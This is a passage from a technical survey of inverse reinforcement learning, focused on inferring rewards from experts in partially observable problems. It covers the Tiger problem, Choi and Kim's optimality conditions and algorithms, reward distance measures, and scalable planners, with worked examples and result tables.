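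*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar first step and then selects a reward by least squares, so the learner doesn't have to specify an anchor. It proves error bounds for demonstrations from a single long trajectory, where each state depends on the last, and gives a version for unknown transitions. The paper describes the selected reward as a standard representative of the feasible rewards and does not claim to remove the ambiguity.

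### Choosing without extra information

Sometimes the learner has no second environment, deadline or credible anchor, but still has to act somewhere new. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways to choose how to act. Most IRL methods pick an arbitrary feasible reward, which works only by luck. The learner can instead prepare for the worst feasible reward, or try to do well on average over the feasible set.

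Averaging over rewards requires choosing how to weight them. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours policies that are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. They instead give equal weight to all rewards whose values and advantages stay within fixed bounds, which makes the expert's possible policies equally likely. As with a Bayesian posterior, the policy that performs best on average is the optimal one for the mean reward, which they call the centroid.

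For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to scale and a constant. The bounds are symmetric in v and −v, so the unknown values cancel in the average. In the states a fully optimal expert visits, the centroid is the reward for copying the expert's action.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids on a 10×10 grid, then reversed the directions of the four movement actions. The resulting agents still tried to repeat the expert's actions as often as possible. This is sensible if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if it was trying to reach a particular place.

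*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops the cautious option. For each possible decision, the learner finds the largest loss under any feasible reward, then picks the decision for which this loss is smallest.

Suppose an agent starts in A with swapped controls, and the learner considers only the rewards in the first two rows of the table. Going to B and staying there earns 13.86 more than staying in A if the expert cares about the room, and 13.86 less if the expert likes the actions. The cautious choice is to toss a fair coin at the start to decide between the two, which gives an expected loss of 6.93 under either reward.

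Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. The loss can be hard to compute when the feasible set is large, and their algorithm handles the narrower problem of judging how much better one given policy is than another. If the loss is too large, they advise collecting more evidence about the reward or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

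## Experts who cannot see the full state: optimality conditions in a POMDP

Every method so far assumes that the expert knows which state it is in. Many experts don't, so they take some actions to find out. A doctor orders a test before choosing a treatment, and a spoken dialogue system asks the user to repeat a request.

The standard model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor of an MDP, but after each action the agent receives an observation z instead of seeing the state. If action a has led to state s', the agent observes z with probability O(s',a,z).

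### The Tiger problem

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains the model with a small example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game starts again.

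The agent can't see the tiger, so it keeps a belief b, a probability for each state. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b'(s') = O(s',a,z) Σ T(s'|s,a) b(s) / P(z|b,a)

The sum over s is the probability of reaching s' after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(s',a,z) gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

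The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears a growl on the left, the belief rises to

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door would now give an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again is better. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5, where opening either door has an expected reward of −45.

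These expected rewards are examples of the reward of a belief:

R(b,a) = Σ b(s)R(s,a)

The expected reward under a belief b is linear in b and in the unknown rewards R(s,a). Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent with a correct model can't earn reward merely by believing that it is in a good state, because its beliefs match the true probabilities of the states.

The belief summarises everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, with R(b,a) as its reward.

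### Rewards for gathering information

Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the penalty for listening is naturally a reward on the action. The state is the side the tiger is on, and opening either door has the same effect on it. A state-only reward R(s) therefore gives no reason to prefer one door to the other, so it can't explain an expert who listens until it assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being on one side and then opens the other door.

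A state-only reward also fails to explain why the expert opens a door when it is fairly sure which side the tiger is on. An expert that wanted the tiger to be on the left would keep listening whenever it thought the tiger was there, because opening a door would move the tiger to a random side. The only state-only rewards that fit the expert's behavior are constant, and under those the expert has no preferences.

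Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. In general, an action does both. A robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and one that drives into a wall learns that it has reached a dead end. The optimal policy weighs the information from an action against its other effects in a single calculation.

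### Finite state controllers

A POMDP policy can be a rule that assigns an action to every belief. It can also be a finite state controller, a graph in which each node has an action and the observation determines which node comes next. An agent using a controller only has to remember its current node.

The optimal controller for the Tiger problem listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls. It has five nodes: three for listening (no lead, a lead of one on the left, a lead of one on the right) and two for opening a door. Other problems need more memory. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the agent needs a lead of five growls. Hansen notes in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* that some POMDPs have no optimal controller with a finite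 number of nodes.

The value of a controller depends on the node and the hidden state:

V(n,s) = R(s,aₙ) + γ Σ T(s'|s,aₙ) O(s',aₙ,z) V(n_z,s')

Here aₙ is the action at node n, n_z is the next node after observation z, and the sum runs over s' and z. An agent at node n with belief b has expected value V(n,b) = Σ b(s)V(n,s). These equations are linear, so a controller's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, as a policy's value is in an MDP.

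In the Tiger problem, write L, S and F for the rewards for listening, finding the prize and finding the tiger. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Choi and Kim use, the five-node controller starts with a value of

3.23L + 0.749S + 0.0233F = 1.93

The coefficients are the discounted numbers of times the agent listens, succeeds and fails.

A learner that ignored the expert's limited observations would misread this behaviour. Over a long run, the expert listens 73 per cent of the time, opens the door with the prize 26 per cent of the time and opens the one with the tiger just under 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner assumes that the expert can see the tiger and is soft-optimal with λ = 1. The two states are mirror images with equal values, so differences in log frequency equal differences in reward. The learner would infer that listening is worth 1.02 more than finding the prize,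 and that finding the tiger is worth only 3.5 less than finding the prize.

### Infinitely many constraints

Choi and Kim extended the optimality condition from 2000 to POMDPs in a 2009 conference paper, then in more detail in 2011. They begin with a learner who knows the environment and has the expert's controller. For example, a company may have a dialogue policy that its engineers wrote by hand but not know what reward would produce it.

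For the expert's controller to be optimal, it must satisfy

V_E(n,b) ≥ V_π(n',b)

for every node n, every belief b at which n is the expert's best node, and every node n' of every other controller π. Each inequality is linear in the reward, but there are infinitely many of them. Beliefs form a continuum, and alternative controllers can have any number of nodes. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, and a learner can rule them all out by checking one departure at a time in each state.

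Choi and Kim check only the beliefs that the expert reaches from its starting belief. In the Tiger problem, these are 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. Choi and Kim also propose three ways to choose a finite set of alternatives to the expert's policy.

### Three finite sets of alternatives

At each node, the learner considers one-step deviations from the expert's controller. Each deviation chooses an action and a next node for each observation, then follows the expert's controller again. With |N| nodes, |A| actions and |Z| observations, there are |A||N|^|Z| alternatives per node, including the expert's own choice, and |N| times that in total. Choi and Kim's example has two nodes, two actions and two observations, so there are 8 alternatives per node and 16 in total.

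In the Tiger problem with rewards of −1 for listening and −100 for finding the tiger, the expert's best behaviour depends on the value of the prize. If the prize is worth less than about 5.68, the expert should listen once more at a belief of 0.97 instead of opening a door. If it is worth more than about 31.7, the expert should already open a door at 0.85. Any prize between these limits leads to the same behaviour, so even a complete description of the controller only narrows the value of the prize to a range whose upper limit is more than five times its lower limit.

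The **dynamic-programming update** is a standard step for improving a controller. It creates a new node for every way of choosing an action and a next node for each observation, and keeps the new nodes that increase the value at some belief. Hansen proved that if a controller is not optimal, the update produces one that is at least as good at every belief and better at some belief. A controller that the update can't improve is therefore optimal.

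Choi and Kim require that no new node has a higher value than the expert's current node at any belief the expert reaches at that node. The two-node example then has 8 alternatives instead of 16. An alternative's value depends on its action and next nodes but not on the node it replaces, so both nodes have the same 8 alternatives.

Kaelbling and colleagues use the witness theorem to avoid generating every combination. For a fixed action, the future value is a sum with one term per observation. If changing several next nodes at once increases the sum, at least one change must increase its own term. The learner can therefore start from the expert's nodes and change the next node for one observation at a time. In the two-node example, each node has two observations, each with one other possible next node, so there are only 4 alternatives.

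This method generates at most |N|²|Z| alternatives for the actions that the expert uses. If the expert never takes a particular action, the controller has no node for that action to start from, so the learner must generate all |N|^|Z| combinations for it.

Whichever set of alternatives the learner uses, it then solves the same kind of linear program as in the fully observed case.

### Necessary but not sufficient

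An optimal expert satisfies all three finite conditions, but Choi and Kim acknowledge that none of them guarantees that the expert is optimal. The problem is most serious for information gathering, as a variant of the Tiger problem shows.

Suppose an expert always opens the left-hand door, and the reward is +10 for the prize, −10 for the tiger and −1 for listening. The expert's controller has a single node. The expert's belief is always 0.5 because the tiger moves after every opening, so its value is 0. Listening once and then returning to the expert's controller is worth −1, because the controller opens the left-hand door whatever the agent has heard. Opening the right-hand door is worth 0. No alternative has a higher value than the expert's policy, so the reward passes all three tests.

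The expert is nevertheless far from optimal under this reward. An agent that listens once and then opens the door away from the growl has an expected reward of 7 for opening the door, and repeating this has a total value of about 9.7. Listening and then acting on what it hears would improve the expert's result, but neither change helps alone.

Hansen's theorem remains true because it covers all beliefs. At a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is clearly better, so a full update would add a node for it. The next update could then use listening. Choi and Kim's version misses this improvement because the expert never reaches a belief of 0.85.

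For this expert to be optimal with these rewards for the two doors, the reward for listening must be at most −5.25. The finite conditions only require it to be at most zero, so a learner that relies on them can't distinguish an expert who avoids listening because of a large penalty from one who could listen without penalty.

Including more beliefs would help, but the learner also lacks some of the expert's plans, because a controller contains only the nodes that the expert can reach from its starting belief. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the full optimal policy for the Tiger problem has extra nodes that an agent starting at a belief of 0.5 never uses. A learner who has only the five-node controller can't recover them.

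### Comparing an expert with itself

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach to the infinite set of alternatives. They study stopping problems, in which an agent gathers observations, each at a cost, until it stops and makes a final choice. The learner watches the same expert in several environments that differ only in the costs of the final choices. It checks whether there are costs under which each strategy does at least as well in its own environment as the strategies from the other environments would.

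Suppose the Tiger game ends when the expert opens a door, and the expert plays two versions of it. It finds the tiger 3 per cent of the time in the first version and 15 per cent in the second. Let e₁ and e₂ be the costs of a mistake in the two versions, and C₁ and C₂ the unknown expected costs of listening. The conditions are

0.03e₁ + C₁ ≤ 0.15e₁ + C₂

0.15e₂ + C₂ ≤ 0.03e₂ + C₁

Adding them gives e₁ ≥ e₂, so a mistake must cost at least as much in the version where the expert is more careful. The learner needs to know only where the tiger was and which door the expert opened. It doesn't need to know how well the expert hears, and it never has to solve a POMDP. It recovers a set of possible costs, which shrinks as it observes more environments.

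Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy prove that inequalities of this kind are necessary and sufficient for a weaker claim than full optimality, one that compares the expert's strategies only with others the expert used in some environment. An expert who listened too little in every environment could still pass. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents the same approach and notes that stopping problems are only a subset of POMDPs. A robot that must move while gathering information falls outside this subset.

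### Experiments with known controllers

The 2009 paper tested the finite conditions on three small problems, and the 2011 paper on five. Besides the Tiger problem, the five were:

- 1d Maze, a row of four cells in which the agent can tell only whether it is at the goal.
- A 5×5 grid in which the agent sees only the walls next to it.
- Heaven/Hell, in which one of two places gives +1 and the other −1, and a priest elsewhere on the map can tell the agent which is which.
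- Rock Sample, in which a rover with a noisy sensor chooses which of three rocks to collect. A good rock gives +10 and a bad one −10.

Choi and Kim computed an approximately optimal controller for each problem and used it as the expert. They then inferred a reward, found an optimal policy for it, and measured how much less this policy earned than the expert under the true reward. The table shows their 2011 results.

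| Problem | Nodes | One-step deviations | Dynamic programming | Witness theorem | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5 | 375 | 75 | 39 | 0 |
| 1d Maze | 3 | 54 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 5×5 grid | 2 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 | 0 |
| Heaven/Hell | 18 | 4.63×10¹⁵ | 2.57×10¹⁴ | 3,260 | 0 |
| Rock Sample | 16 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 | 13.42 |

The three middle columns give the number of alternatives. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of observations. Heaven/Hell has 11 observations, so only the witness method could solve it, taking 6.2 seconds. On Rock Sample, the witness method took 3.8 seconds, compared with 19 for dynamic programming and 78 for one-step deviations. The saving was smaller on the grid, where the expert uses only two of the four actions and the two unused actions account for 1,024 of the 1,044 alternatives.

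With a suitable sparsity penalty, all three methods found the same reward, so using the smaller sets did not worsen the result in these tests. On Rock Sample, that reward led to a policy that lost nearly two-thirds of the expert policy's value of 21.11. The expert's policy was also optimal under the learned reward, so at least two policies were equally good under that reward, and the planner found one that does badly under the true reward. Choi and Kim suggest that the preference for wide margins and sparse rewards is to blame, because it may select an unsuitable reward from the many that satisfy the constraints.

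The four perfect scores don't show that the learned rewards were correct. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell, but the learned reward gives +1 for each step in the direction the expert takes, first to the priest and then to heaven. This is close to a reward for copying the expert's policy, and a reward of that kind can explain any deterministic expert in an MDP. If someone moved the priest, the agent would still be rewarded for walking to the old location. In the 1d Maze, the true reward is the same for both actions at the goal, but the learned reward is positive only for moving left, because the expert always moves left there.

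All five problems are small. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* states that the benchmarks are simple because POMDP policies are hard to compute, and notes that learning from a known policy is easier than from trajectories.

### Comparing rewards by distance or by value

Choi and Kim scored the learned rewards by the value of the resulting policies because numerical closeness can be misleading. They illustrate this with two alternatives to the true reward in the Tiger problem:

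| Reward | Listen | Prize | Tiger | Distance from true reward | Value of its optimal policy under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Learned | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Alternative | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over all states and actions. The alternative reward is closer to the true one than the learned reward is, but it leads to a worse policy. It rewards the agent for listening, so an agent that never opened a door would earn 12.2 under the alternative reward but lose 4 under the true one.

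The linear program favors sparse rewards and had set the reward for listening to zero. Choi and Kim returned it to −1 with a transformation that preserves optimal policies, and the table shows the transformed reward. Potential shaping also preserves optimal policies when the state is hidden, because a potential Φ(s) lowers the value of every policy from belief b by the same amount, Σ b(s)Φ(s).

The learned value of 5.68 for the prize is also the lower limit derived above, so this reward lies on the edge of the feasible set. The alternative lies just outside it, because its reward for listening makes listening for a third growl very slightly better than opening a door at a belief of 0.97. The solution to a linear program typically lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where another choice is just as good as the expert's. This may be why Choi and Kim found that numerical errors often affected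 whether the expert's policy was optimal for the learned reward.

Later researchers designed distances that account for behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that the ordinary distance can be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, and large between rewards that rank them identically. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes EPIC, which Gleave and others proposed in 2020. EPIC first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes the effect of potential shaping, then measures their correlation. A small EPIC distance limits how much value an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

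*STARC* (2023) shows that this limit does not cover the kind of loss that usually matters in practice, and that a large EPIC distance does not imply a large loss. STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. The earlier results on wrong discount factors use these distances, which approach 1 for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate note that almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5.

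These distances compare two rewards directly, so researchers don't need to compute a policy for either one. That would have saved Choi and Kim some work, since solving a POMDP takes the most computation in their evaluation. But computing either the distance or the value lost requires the true reward, so researchers can use these measures only in tests where it is known.

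## Learning from an expert's record of actions and observations

A learner rarely has the expert's controller. More often it has a record of the expert's actions and observations, such as the questions an operator asked callers and the words a speech recogniser returned. Choi and Kim consider this the more practical case. The learner still knows the starting belief, the discount factor, and the transition and observation probabilities.

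### Rebuilding the expert's beliefs

The learner begins with the starting belief and applies Bayes' rule to each action and observation in the log. The result is the belief the expert held at each step, provided the expert reasoned correctly with the same model. In the Tiger problem, a log might begin like this:

| Step | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
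| 0 | 0.5 | Listen | Growl on the left |
| 1 | 0.85 | Listen | Growl on the left |
| 2 | 0.97 | Open the right-hand door | Uninformative |
| 3 | 0.5 | Listen | … |

The log contains only the actions and observations, and the learner works out the beliefs. It never finds out where the tiger was, so it replaces each feature with its average under the belief:

φ(b,a) = Σ b(s)φ(s,a)

If the reward is α·φ(s,a), the expected reward for taking action a under belief b is α·φ(b,a), which is still linear in the unknown weights. For example, with one feature each for listening, finding the prize and finding the tiger, opening the right-hand door at step 2 counts as 0.97 of a prize and 0.03 of a tiger. With a discount factor of 0.75, the discounted totals for steps 0 to 2 are 1.75 for listening, 0.546 for the prize and 0.017 for the tiger.

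Averaging such totals over many logs estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E. The averages are correct in the long run because an expert with a correct belief of 0.97 is wrong 3 per cent of the time. For the optimal five-node controller, they approach 3.23, 0.749 and 0.0233, the same discounted counts used to calculate its value.

A log is finite, so its value omits any later rewards. If every reward is between -1 and 1, stopping a Tiger log after 20 steps changes its value by at most 0.013. Heaven/Hell has a discount factor of 0.99, so even stopping after 300 steps, as Choi and Kim do, leaves out about 5 per cent of the total discounted weight.

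### Three iterative algorithms

Choi and Kim propose three algorithms that take as input a list of features, the record of the expert's actions and observations, and the POMDP without its reward. Each algorithm repeatedly chooses reward weights that favour the expert over the policies found so far, then runs a POMDP solver to find the optimal controller for those weights.

The value-margin method extends the trajectory algorithm of 2000. It collects every distinct belief in the logs and, in each round, solves the linear program

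maximise Σ p(V_E(b) − V_π(b)) − κ‖α·φ‖₁

subject to |αᵢ| ≤ 1 for every weight

The sum runs over the collected beliefs b and the policies π found so far. The function p leaves positive differences unchanged and doubles negative ones, and κ is the weight of the usual sparsity penalty. To estimate V_E(b), the learner averages the discounted reward that follows the first appearance of b in each log that contains it.

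If a competing controller never reaches b, it has no obvious node to start from, so Choi and Kim use the highest value that any of its nodes would give at b. Comparing values only at the starting belief would have avoided this problem, but using the additional beliefs narrowed the search and worked better in their tests. The method stops when the newest policy's value is within ε of the expert's at every collected belief, or after a fixed number of rounds.

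The feature-margin method uses Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program instead, and stops when the expert's margin over the policies found so far is at most ε. The learner can calculate each controller's feature expectations exactly. It solves linear equations for the discounted number of times the agent is in state s at node n, multiplies each count by the features of that state and the node's action, and adds up the results. The projection method works as it does in an MDP, and stops when the current mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's.

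### Why return one reward and not a mixture

In an MDP, Abbeel and Ng could finish by mixing the policies on the list to match the expert. Choi and Kim want a reward, and they point out that there is no way to recover one that produces the mixed policy. A mixture's value is the average of its components' values, so the mixture is optimal only under a reward that makes every component optimal. In the two-room example with a state-only reward, "always stay" and "move once, then stay" are both optimal from room A only if the rooms have equal rewards, but then every policy is optimal and the reward doesn't explain the expert's behavior.

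The two feature-based methods therefore return the weights whose optimal policy has feature expectations closest to μ_E. If the value-margin method runs out of rounds, it returns the weights whose policy has the smallest worst-case difference in value.

This choice weakens the guarantee. The values of the returned policy and the expert's policy still differ by at most the distance between their feature expectations, but that distance can be well above ε when the algorithm stops, because a mixture of policies can match the expert even if none of the policies in it comes close. Choi and Kim only hope that the returned reward will resemble the expert's.

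### Results with 2,000 trajectories

Choi and Kim tested the algorithms on the same five problems as before, with 2,000 trajectories for each experiment. They varied the features to see how much the methods depend on well-chosen features. "Compact" features group all state-action pairs with the same true reward, so they give the learner a strong hint. The "redundant" set adds unnecessary features to these. The other sets have one feature per state, or one per state-action pair. The table gives the true value of the optimal policy for each learned reward.

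| Problem | Features | Value margin | Feature margin | Projection | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6, state-action | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 1d Maze | 8, state-action | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5×5 grid | 100, state-action | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heaven/Hell | 5, compact | 8.49 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20, state | 5.70 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 80, state-action | 8.47 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
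| Rock Sample | 11, compact | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 | 21.11 |
| Rock Sample | 17, redundant | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 | 21.11 |
| Rock Sample | 1,024, state-action | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 | 21.11 |

The feature-based methods matched the expert on Heaven/Hell with every set of features. The value-margin method fell to 5.70 with state features, even though those features can represent the true reward exactly. On Rock Sample, it did slightly better than the other two methods with the short feature lists, but with 1,024 features it produced a reward whose optimal policy loses 26.42.

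On Rock Sample, the linear programs that use the expert's full controller learned a reward that led to a policy with a value of only 7.69. The projection method reached 19.05 from logs alone, with about as many unknown rewards. This is probably because the iterative methods solve for the optimal policy of each candidate reward and compare its behaviour with the expert's, whereas the linear programs check only that the expert does at least as well as a limited set of alternatives.

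As with the linear programs, a high score may come from a reward for copying the expert. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the projection method gives the highest weights to the pairs the expert visits more often than the current mixture does.

### Why values can mislead

Choi and Kim explain that the value-margin method is weak because very different weights can give very similar values. In the Tiger problem, for example, a round might produce rewards of 0.5 for listening, 0.5 for the prize and −0.3 for the tiger. An agent with these rewards should listen forever, because opening a door can never earn more than listening. Listening forever is worth 2, and the expert's policy is worth 1.98. Across the five beliefs in the expert's logs, the gap in value is at most 0.04, so the reward looks almost perfect by this measure.

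The two policies have different feature expectations: 4, 0 and 0 for the agent that always listens, and 3.23, 0.749 and 0.0233 for the expert, a distance of about 1.08. Under the true reward, the first policy has a value of −4 and the expert's has a value of 1.93. Policies with similar values under the learned weights can have very different values under the true weights. Matching the feature expectations closely limits the difference in value for all weights of bounded size.

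When results were averaged over 100 trials of the Tiger problem, the feature-margin method also needed the fewest trajectories to get close to the expert. The projection method was worst with few trajectories but improved quickly, while the value-margin method needed many trajectories to find a nearly optimal solution.

### The cost of planning

These algorithms solve a full POMDP planning problem in every round. Planning took an average of 78.8 per cent of the computing time across the 27 combinations of method, problem and features. Only 11 of the combinations reached the share of more than 95 per cent that Choi and Kim give in their conclusion. The runs on Rock Sample took between 2 and 9 hours. According to the paper, the intermediate problems are harder than ordinary ones because the tentative rewards and their optimal policies are complicated.

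Fully observed IRL has been applied to much larger problems than partially observed IRL. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Optimization* describes a method for MDPs with 200 million states, whereas Choi and Kim's version of Rock Sample has 129.

POMDP planners have improved since 2011. Wizwand's *POMDP Planning on RockSample (11, 11)*, a leaderboard with results from November 2025, covers a version of the RockSample problem with 247,808 states. SARSOP, one of the planners that Choi and Kim suggested trying, scores 19.09 on it, while recurrent PPO, a neural policy with memory, scores 6.3. Each score is for solving a single planning problem with a known reward, and IRL has to solve such a problem repeatedly.

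Other planners work online, choosing one action at a time from the current belief. The planner in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025) handled a simulated helicopter emergency that required about 150 planning steps. But an online planner has to run again after every observation, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) notes. An IRL learner that needed feature expectations would have to run such a planner through many simulated episodes in every round.

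### Planning with a fixed amount of memory

In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rebuild the expert's beliefs from the log in the same way, but their learner searches for the best randomized controller with a fixed number of memory nodes instead of planning over beliefs. It uses maximum causal entropy to choose among policies that match the expert.

The unknowns are the controller's action probabilities and the discounted visits to each state and action. In an MDP the corresponding problem is convex. Here the agent must choose the same way in states that look the same, which adds the constraint

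x(s,a) = x(s) Σ O(z|s) π(a|z)

where x(s) and x(s,a) are the discounted visits and the sum runs over observations z. Two unknowns, x(s) and π(a|z), multiply each other, so the problem is no longer convex. Djeumou and colleagues replace the product with a linear approximation around the previous solution and solve a linear program that allows only small changes to the policy. They then compute the new policy's actual visit counts. If the result is better, they keep the policy and allow larger changes. Otherwise they return to the old policy and allow smaller ones.

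At each reward update, the planner starts from the last policy rather than from scratch. Guided cost learning saves time in a similar way in fully observed problems. Rawat and Rust explain that it improves the policy for only a few iterations per reward update.

The table compares the planner with SARSOP on single planning problems with known rewards and a one-hour limit. In Evade, the agent must reach a destination before a faster player catches it, and in Intercept it must catch a player who is trying to leave.

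| Problem | States | Fixed-memory planner | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no memory | 17 | 39.24 in 0.1 s | 47.83 in 0.24 s |
| Maze, ten memory nodes | 161 | 46.32 in 2 s | – |
| Rock, no memory | 550 | 19.68 in 12 s | 19.83 in 0.05 s |
| Intercept | 1,321 | 19.81 in 13 s | 19.81 in 81 s |
| Evade, small | 2,081 | 96.79 in 26 s | 95.28 in 3,600 s |
| Evade, large | 36,361 | 94.97 in 3,600 s | No policy |

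SARSOP is faster and slightly better on the small problems, while the fixed-memory planner can handle larger ones. The fixed-memory planner guarantees only a local optimum, and its memory has to be large enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour. In the Tiger problem, a controller without memory acts on the latest growl alone, so at least 15 per cent of the doors it opens have the tiger behind them, compared with 3 per cent for the expert. No reward can make such a controller match the expert, and a learner that keeps adjusting the reward to achieve a match will increase the reward for the prize and the penalty for the tiger without limit.

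### Replacing the POMDP with an MDP

The approach that needs the least computation is to turn the problem into an MDP, infer the reward there and use it in the original POMDP. Hussein, Begum and Petrik did this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations* for a robot that teaches social greetings and the names of objects. The hidden state is whether the pupil is complying, and the robot can give a command, prompt the pupil, praise the pupil or end the session.

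They tried two conversions. The simpler one treats each possible observation as a state. The other divides the range of beliefs into segments, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent confidence that the pupil is complying, and treats each segment as a state. They applied the IRL method of 2000 to both. The table shows how often the robot chose the correct action with four new participants.

| Source of the reward | Greetings | Object names |
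|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim, dynamic programming | 87.5% | 80% |
| Choi and Kim, witness theorem | 89.6% | 65% |
| Designed by hand | 91.6% | 85% |
| Belief segments | 93.75% | 85% |
| Observations as states | 100% | 90% |

The rewards from Choi and Kim's methods made the robot continue prompting until it was almost certain that the pupil had complied. The simplest conversion did best, but the problem had only two hidden states and the test was very small. The robot's perception was also good, so a single observation usually revealed the state.

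Treating observations as states would fail in the Tiger problem. The expert listens again after a first growl on the left and opens a door after a second, but both growls would lead to the same MDP state. Belief segments avoid this because the expert is more confident after the second growl. But they introduce a different error, since an MDP reward can assign any number to each segment, including a bonus for being certain. In a POMDP, the reward of a belief has to be an average of the hidden states' rewards, so converting the MDP reward back to a POMDP reward may lose the part that explained the expert's behaviour.

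Another option is to add just enough memory to the observations. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) searches for a small automaton whose state, together with the current observation, makes the next observation as predictable as possible. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL on pairs of automaton state and observation. The designer must supply labels for important observations, such as "at the coffee machine". The method learned four errands in a simulated office, including fetching coffee before going to a desk. Apprenticeship learning and maximum-entropy IRL without the added memory failed on all four.

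*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* also approximates a POMDP by a finite MDP and proves bounds on the error in the optimal value. This result is for planning with a known reward.

### Learned summaries of the past

Problems with camera images or continuous movement have too many states to compute exact beliefs. Deep learning methods instead compress the history into a vector, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) shows that imitation in a POMDP reduces to matching the expert's distribution over such learned vectors, much as imitation in an MDP reduces to matching occupancy measures.

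The summary of past observations and actions has to keep the information needed to choose the next action. Gangwani (2019), in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, trained the summary and the policy together using GAIL's imitation objective, and added training tasks such as predicting future observations. On simulated walking tasks with partial observations, this worked much better than training the summary separately from the policy.

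*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared encoders on eight tasks and found that an encoding that allows accurate reconstruction of the belief is not necessarily a good input for control. Pretraining the encoder for the task sometimes helped a great deal, but it hurt when the encoder discarded uncertainty that the agent needed to gather information. In IRL, such an omission could make an expert's information gathering look like a preference for the action itself.

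Some recent robotics methods learn an explicit reward but avoid long histories. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) puts a short-range planner inside the imitation loop and uses partial observations as demonstrations, because full observation histories would quickly become intractable. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) learns the environment's dynamics, reward, values and policy together, so it doesn't need a known POMDP.

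The 2026 method's reward depends on two consecutive encoded observations, and the demonstrations contain no actions. The reward can therefore penalize an action only through a visible effect. It also can't distinguish a first growl from a second unless each observation already includes some history.

### When the known model is wrong

Methods that explicitly reconstruct the expert's beliefs depend on accurate transition and observation probabilities. Suppose the expert in the tiger problem hears correctly 85 per cent of the time, but the learner assumes 65 per cent. After two growls on the left, the learner calculates a 0.78 probability that the tiger is on the left, instead of 0.97. When the expert opens the right door, it appears willing to accept a 22 per cent chance of meeting the tiger, so the learner will underestimate how much the expert wants to avoid it.

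*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the average error in rebuilt beliefs in terms of the errors in the two sets of probabilities. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) estimates those probabilities from recorded actions and observations. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control with Unknown States* (Lian, Xue and Nguyen, 2025) addresses control systems with quadratic costs and reconstructs the cost weights from the expert's inputs and outputs without observing its states.

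## Inferring the expert's beliefs together with the reward

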